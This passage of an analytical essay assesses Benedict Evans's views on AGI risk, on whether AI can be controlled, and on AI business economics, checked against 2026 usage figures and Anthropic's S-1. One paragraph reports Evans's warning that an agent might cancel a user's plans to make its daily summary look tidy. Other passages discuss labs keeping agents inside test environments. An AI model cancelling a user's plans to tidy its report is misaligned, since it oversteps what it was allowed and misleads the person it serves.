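So believing that AI is "probably just software" is not enough to justify dismissing the danger. Evans would need to argue that the danger is extremely small, or that precautions do almost nothing to reduce it. He makes the second argument when discussing control. The same calculation can be abused, though, because anybody can justify any expense by inventing a big enough disaster. Pascal's wager, which Evans mentions only in passing, has the same weakness: it argues that even a small chance of heaven makes it worth believing in God. The probability therefore needs some evidence behind it, and the surveys that Evans dismisses are of some use here. They can't establish that AGI is coming, but they can show whether the people who know most about AI consider the danger negligible, and many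 do not. Garton Ash cites Elon Musk, who expects an age of abundance but still sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that robots will kill everyone.

Evans also says that people know meteorites could destroy mankind and are "not really looking for them". But governments do sometimes pay for protection against unlikely disasters. NASA has searched for large asteroids for decades, and in 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into a small one to change its orbit.

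Even good theory does not rule out dangerous surprises. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, describes Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout caused deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. They understood their bomb far better than anybody understands a language model. Evans treats the lack of theory as a reason not to trust predictions of AGI, but it is also a reason not to trust claims that a new model will be safe.

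### What usage can't measure

Evans's surveys of use are a sensible way to find out whether ChatGPT has changed office work, but they are of very little use for judging the danger from a few powerful systems inside laboratories. Knowing that a lawyer opens a chatbot twice a month doesn't help us work out what an unreleased model can do on its developer's own computers. His argument about organisations has the same limit. A company may need an 18-month sales process before it changes how it pays bills, but nobody has to buy an agent before it can break into a network.

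Someone who thinks AGI is nonsense can still think the labs are unsafe. Newport, who is not writing about Evans, takes this position in *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*. He blames recent trouble on reckless experiments by labs chasing superintelligence. He wants somebody to intervene, and thinks the labs could build useful products and follow ordinary safety rules instead.

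Evans seems to have said little about any of this in his main work of early 2026. The May deck has no slide on AGI or safety. In his long interview with Thompson, he warned that OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, might cancel a user's plans to make a daily summary look tidier, but he did not discuss larger dangers. He gave his direct replies in 2024, before agents could do most of what worries people now.

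### Can anybody control it?

The most practical of those replies was that trying to control AI is futile. In *Ways to think about AGI*, Evans assumed for the sake of argument that the doomers were right, and asked what anybody could do. He pointed out that the technology was public and open-source models were spreading. Training and running the models took a lot of expensive chips in 2024, but he thought that within a decade the models would be more efficient and the chips would be everywhere. "In the end," he wrote, "you can't ban mathematics." If AI was like nuclear fission, he argued, it was a version that let anyone build a bomb in the garage.

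In his February 2026 essay on OpenAI, Evans described a very different industry, comparing AI models with computer chips. The cost of each transistor kept falling, but the cost of a state-of-the-art chip factory doubled every four years, an observation known as Rock's Law. Dozens of companies once made the most advanced chips, and now he counts only one, TSMC. If AI goes the same way, he wrote, perhaps "only a handful of companies" will be able to keep building competitive models. That would make oversight much easier, because governments would have a few companies to inspect instead of many small developers.

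Evans hasn't exactly contradicted himself, since he presents the handful as a possibility. In a footnote to the same essay, he allows for the opposite, a huge number of models of all sizes, some running free on people's own devices. He described both extremes to Contagious in early 2024. Economists and lawyers also disagree about which outcome to expect, and the law review article *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) disputes prominent antitrust scholars' warnings that a few firms will end up with the market. But Evans drew a firm conclusion about control in 2024 from only one of the two outcomes, and he does not appear to have revisited it.

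The two views are compatible if the frontier is considered separately from less capable models. Building the most capable model may get more expensive every year, while any given level of capability gets cheaper and spreads. Evans's figures fit this pattern. His May 2026 deck says that labs build a new frontier model every six to nine months, and that the efficiency of running models improves by a factor of 50 to 100 each year. In the OpenAI essay, he put Chinese developers about six months behind the frontier. A dangerous new ability would then appear first at a few companies that a government could supervise, and reach many more people months or years later.

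In that case, oversight can't keep the ability out of the world forever, but it can allow time to test new models before release and to fix the software they might attack. It would help most against accidents inside the labs, which by definition happen at the frontier, and least against someone misusing an old model that anyone can download. Evans's point that it will all happen anyway "on a scale of decades" is a much stronger argument against a permanent ban than against a year's delay.

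He also argues against regulation by saying that a law on AI would be like a law on spreadsheets. He told Contagious that cars cause many problems, from emissions to low-density suburbs, and that only some are engineering problems a carmaker can fix. General Motors can fit seatbelts but can't make people wear them. That is a good argument against holding OpenAI responsible for everything people do with a chatbot. It works less well for a lab that has to keep its own agents inside a test environment, because that is an engineering problem only the lab can fix.

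Governments have already begun to use the control that Evans thought they would not have. In June, Willison (2026) quoted a complaint about American limits on which companies could use frontier models. The complaint was that labs earn back much of the cost of training in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay costs them money, and that nobody would build a $100 billion data center to serve only the customers the government allows.

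## How his claims about usage, revenue and competition have held up

Evans's claims about AGI can't be judged yet, but many of his claims about the AI business can be checked against later figures. Most of these come from *How will OpenAI compete?*, a February 2026 essay that the press treated as a verdict on the company. Much of the essay describes the market as it stood that month, and those descriptions can be judged only on whether they were accurate then. A few passages are forecasts, such as his doubt that better models will win over people who rarely use a chatbot. He also leaves some questions open, such as who will invent the next uses of AI, and these can't be marked right or wrong.

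### How much people use ChatGPT

Evans credited OpenAI with one clear lead, its 800 to 900 million weekly users. That fits OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), which had reported more than 800 million in December. But he thought the lead looked fragile, because only 5 percent of users paid and, according to OpenAI's "2025 wrapped" promotion, 80 percent had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025. He concluded that usage was "a mile wide but an inch deep".

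The 80 percent of users who sent fewer than 1,000 messages in the year averaged less than 2.7 a day. Evans then described them as using ChatGPT "a couple of times a week at most", which doesn't follow. Someone who sent two messages every day would have sent 730 in the year and still been in that group, as would someone who joined on December 1 and sent 30 a day. Evans allowed that use had probably grown during the year, but a count of messages doesn't show how many days people sent them on. His remark that far more American teenagers used ChatGPT a few times a week or less than used it several times a day is better evidence for his point.

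By the same figures, 20 percent of users, or 160 to 180 million people, sent 1,000 messages or more, but only 40 to 45 million people paid. If both percentages describe the same users, at least three-quarters of the heavier users paid nothing. So OpenAI also had trouble getting people who already used ChatGPT a lot to pay, which is a different problem from the one Evans stressed.

At $20 a month, 40 to 45 million subscribers would bring in about $10 billion a year. This estimate is rough because OpenAI also sells cheaper and more expensive plans, and it excludes revenue from business customers and advertising.

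On Hacker News, one reader asked whether 5 percent was so low, and what share of Google's or Meta's users pay. Others answered that advertisers pay for those users, and that each free ChatGPT user costs far more to serve than they do. Evans had partly addressed this in the essay, describing OpenAI's advertising project as partly a way to cover the cost of users who don't pay. The reader's point is still a good one. With roughly 800 million free users, OpenAI would need about $12.50 a year from each in advertising to match the $10 billion from subscribers. Whether that would be enough depends on the cost of serving them, which the share of users who pay doesn't measure.

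Use has deepened since then. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reported in June that people on its individual plans were using ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time. That counts against the idea that light users stay that way. It doesn't refute Evans's claim that most users lacked a daily habit, because someone can go from using ChatGPT one day a week to three without using it daily.

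Message counts also miss a change in what a message can do. A request for a synonym and a request that sets an AI agent working for hours each count as one message. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, examines the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. Its active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Most of the authors work for OpenAI and the other two were its paid contractors, but the paper also reports lower and more uneven adoption outside the company than inside it.

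Companies vary widely in how much they use AI, which supports Evans. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* compared the top 10 percent of companies by AI use with typical ones, counting output tokens, the pieces of words that a model writes. In January the top companies generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user as typical ones, and by June 8.3 times as many. OpenAI thought many organisations were still using simple chat assistants. Tokens are a poor measure of value, as OpenAI admitted, because a short answer can be worth more than a long one. But the split between a few heavy users and many light ones is close to what Evans said about Copilot.

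### Whether a better model gets more use

OpenAI hoped that advertising would let it give free users its most expensive models, and that they would then use ChatGPT more. Evans argued that a better model might not help people who couldn't think of anything to do with ChatGPT that week. He thought it "at least equally likely" that a blank screen had left them stuck, or that a chatbot was the wrong product for what they needed.

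OpenAI has since studied the question for a different group of people, the users of its two business plans. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), by Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar, covers a period in which the company released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), weekly requests to frontier models per active user rose by a factor of 3.5 between April 20 and November 22, while total requests per active user rose by a factor of only 1.4.

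Suppose an employee sent 100 requests a week in April, 10 of them to a frontier model. By November the same employee would be sending 140, 35 of them to a frontier model. The frontier share has risen from 10 to 25 percent, while total use has grown by 40 percent. So a good part of the headline figure comes from people moving to better models for work they already gave to AI. A 40 percent rise in seven months is still substantial, but better models need not have caused all of it. Employers may have pushed staff to use AI more, or connected it to more of the company's files.

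The study also compared 19 departments, such as research and sales, to see whether use grew faster where the model had improved more. It measured improvement with GDPval, a benchmark of self-contained professional tasks. The correlation between the gains from GPT-5.6 and growth in the frontier models' share of use was 0.34, which means differences in benchmark gains account for about 12 percent of the differences in growth. With only 19 departments, chance would produce a correlation this strong, positive or negative, about 15 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that better models lead to more use, and the study concluded that benchmarks leave out some of what drives usage.

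None of this tests Evans's forecast directly. He was writing about people who open a free chatbot and can't think what to ask, whereas OpenAI studied people who had work to do and whose employers had already bought the product. A fair test would give some light users a better model, leave others with the old one, and compare how often each group came back.

### Why he expects models to become commodities

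In February, Evans counted about half a dozen organisations with frontier models of roughly equal capability, which overtook each other every few weeks. He knew of no way for one of them to build a lead that the others could never match. Windows had such a lead because of a network effect, in which its users attracted developers, whose programs attracted more users. By contrast, an app built on an AI model can send its requests to any of several suppliers, and the customer doesn't know or care which one.

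Evans argued that when products are this similar, brand and distribution decide who wins. Google and Meta already have enormous distribution, meaning access to users. He expected much of the value to come from new products built on top of the models, as it had on the web, and in May he made this his provisional thesis.

Google is the obvious test of the distribution part of Evans's forecast. It can show AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, to people who came to look something up and never chose to use a chatbot. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in February 2026 that its Gemini app had passed 750 million monthly users, up from 650 million a quarter earlier. That supports Evans's description of Gemini's rapid gains, but it can't confirm his forecast because the announcement came two weeks before his essay. The figure also isn't directly comparable with ChatGPT's weekly count,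 because a monthly count includes people who opened the app only once that month.

Distribution doesn't guarantee use either. Microsoft had better access to office workers than anyone, but by Evans's account many of those given Copilot hardly used it. He also listed Microsoft, Amazon and Apple as companies that had failed to produce a competitive frontier model, despite having so many customers.

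### Anthropic's accounts

A commodity sells for little more than it costs to produce one more unit. Outsiders could check whether this was true of Anthropic's business once the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, ahead of its stock market listing. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that first-half revenue was about 13.5 times what it had been a year earlier. Of the $80.7 billion net loss, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge for notes that had gained value. Excluding stock-based pay and some other items, the company's operating margin rose from minus 13 percent in the first quarter to 19 percent in the second.

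Computing costs fell even more sharply relative to sales. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's S-1*, calculated that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in early 2025, and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic could not have lowered that ratio so far if it were selling an undifferentiated product at cost.

Anthropic's revenue rose 45 percent to $16.8 billion in the third quarter, after more than doubling the quarter before, and its adjusted margin fell to 11 percent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the slowdown largely to a period when the practical quality of Anthropic's models slipped relative to its rivals', though he also mentioned claims that demand is seasonal. If he is right, the slowdown supports Evans's claim that customers aren't locked in, since some leave when a model falls behind. But it also suggests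 that models aren't a commodity to those customers, because they care which one they use.

Evans can fairly reply that he never denied Anthropic's strength with businesses. In February he complained that the company topped the benchmarks with no consumer product and "close to zero consumer awareness". In June, MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* quoted an Emarketer analyst who agreed that Claude had a solid base of business users but was not competitive among consumers. By May Evans had also limited his commodity claim to most general and consumer uses, and was presenting coding as the example of product-market fit. The Korea Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO as Nvidia scandal rattles AI stocks* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who use its models for coding.

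So Evans's claim, as he put it in May, mostly doesn't cover Anthropic's sales. They are harder to reconcile with his February essay, where he wrote that much of OpenAI's predicament applied to everyone else in the field. The exception is now very large, since Anthropic took in more in the third quarter than ChatGPT's subscribers would pay in a year on the estimate above.

The filing also gives some support to the argument about distribution. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which compete with it. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted 11,900 customers worth more than $100,000 a year each, up from 950 in September 2025. Anthropic has clearly reached large companies, but partly through the firms that Evans expects to have the advantage.

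### Objections, and his replies

A Hacker News reader also objected that startups don't train foundation models, so OpenAI could use its own to compete with them. Evans replied, rather curtly, that the reader had missed the point, because companies don't have to own a model if the important products only need to call one. The reader then brought up OpenAI's 900 million users, its cash and its early access to its own models. Evans answered that Microsoft, Google and Meta also had enormous reach, but they didn't build everything on the internet and couldn't have.

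That is a good answer to the idea that OpenAI will build everything, but it is less convincing against another reader's prediction that the labs would take over the most profitable applications one at a time. This reader pointed out that Anthropic had moved into programming tools with Claude Code, and asked why it would leave legal work to a startup such as Harvey. Parekh credits Claude Code and Claude Cowork with driving Anthropic's growth. Value did move to an application, as Evans expected, but a lab owned it. Other industries may be harder to enter, since, as someone else in the thread noted, a lab that sells "Claude for Accountants" has to explain why ordinary Claude won't do.

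A third reader paid $200 a month for a model that scored only a few percent higher on benchmarks, and found it five times more useful. A small gain in accuracy can remove a large share of the errors users have to find and fix. Going from 85 to 90 percent correct, for example, cuts errors by a third, from 15 to 10 in every hundred. People who delegate long tasks may pay a lot for that, but somebody who wants a recipe probably won't, so this reader's experience fits Evans's narrower version of the claim.

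Dubach makes the opposite objection, that Evans is too hesitant to call AI models commodities. Writing about the late-2025 deck, he pointed to dozens of models with similar performance and a 97 percent fall in OpenAI's prices since GPT-3. He thought consultants were already making the money, and cited the $3 billion of generative AI bookings that Accenture expected for its 2025 fiscal year. Anthropic's accounts weaken Dubach's argument more than Evans's. Falling prices reduce a company's margins only if its costs fall more slowly, and Anthropic's compute cost for each dollar of revenue fell by about four-fifths between early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. In one quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in almost four times the generative AI bookings that Accenture had expected for all of fiscal 2025.

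### Spending and share prices

Anthropic's current high margins might not be enough to pay for the computing it has ordered. Tully added up seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that 70 percent of the total, about $441 billion, could not be cancelled. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would need more than six years of revenue to cover that. Evans had asked in February whether such spending would buy OpenAI a lasting advantage or just "a seat at the table", and nobody can answer that yet.

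AI shares then fell sharply in the autumn, but a fall in the whole sector is little evidence for or against Evans's claim, which was about which companies would keep the profits. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026), reported that investors were worried about the midterm elections as well as about financing and returns, and a scandal at Nvidia was also moving prices. Meanwhile, Anthropic sold its shares above the proposed range and raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

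### The record so far

| Claim | Type | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most ChatGPT users use it lightly (February 2026) | Description | Use has deepened since; message counts don't prove "a couple of times a week" | Mixed |
| A better model may not help people with no use for it (February) | Forecast | Business use rose, but nobody tested idle consumers | Too early |
| Anthropic is weak with consumers (February) | Description | An Emarketer analyst agreed in June | Held |
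| Distribution favors Google and Meta (February) | Forecast | Gemini was gaining users before the essay; Copilot shows the limits | Too early |
| Coding is the clearest product-market fit (May) | Description | Coding brings in most of Anthropic's revenue | Held |
| Models are commodities in most general and consumer uses (May) | Description | Business customers pay well for quality, mainly in coding | Mixed |
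| Value will move to products built on the models (May) | Forecast | It did in coding, but the labs own leading products | Too early |

None of these claims has clearly failed, but that is to Evans's credit only if some of them could have. His descriptions could have failed, since he would have been plainly wrong about both Anthropic and coding if Anthropic's filing had shown that most of its revenue came from consumers. His forecasts are much harder to prove wrong, because he rarely gives a date or number and usually allows for the opposite. He wrote that a better model was at least as likely to leave light users stuck as not, which is compatible with either result. His February essay likewise allowed for both a handful of surviving model makers and a great many.

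Because of these qualifications, Evans's record is better evidence of how well he describes the market than of how well he predicts it. The qualifications are honest, though, and a confident forecast would not have been better just because it was easier to check.

Evans's claim that no known mechanism would let one lab pull permanently ahead is the most vulnerable to being proved wrong. He allowed that continuous learning or an advantage of scale from access to private data might change this. Anthropic is betting on a different mechanism, using AI to improve AI. Mowshowitz reads its filing to mean that this is the core business plan and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. If one lab succeeded first and the others could not catch up, Evans would be wrong about models being commodities, even with the qualifier "so far".
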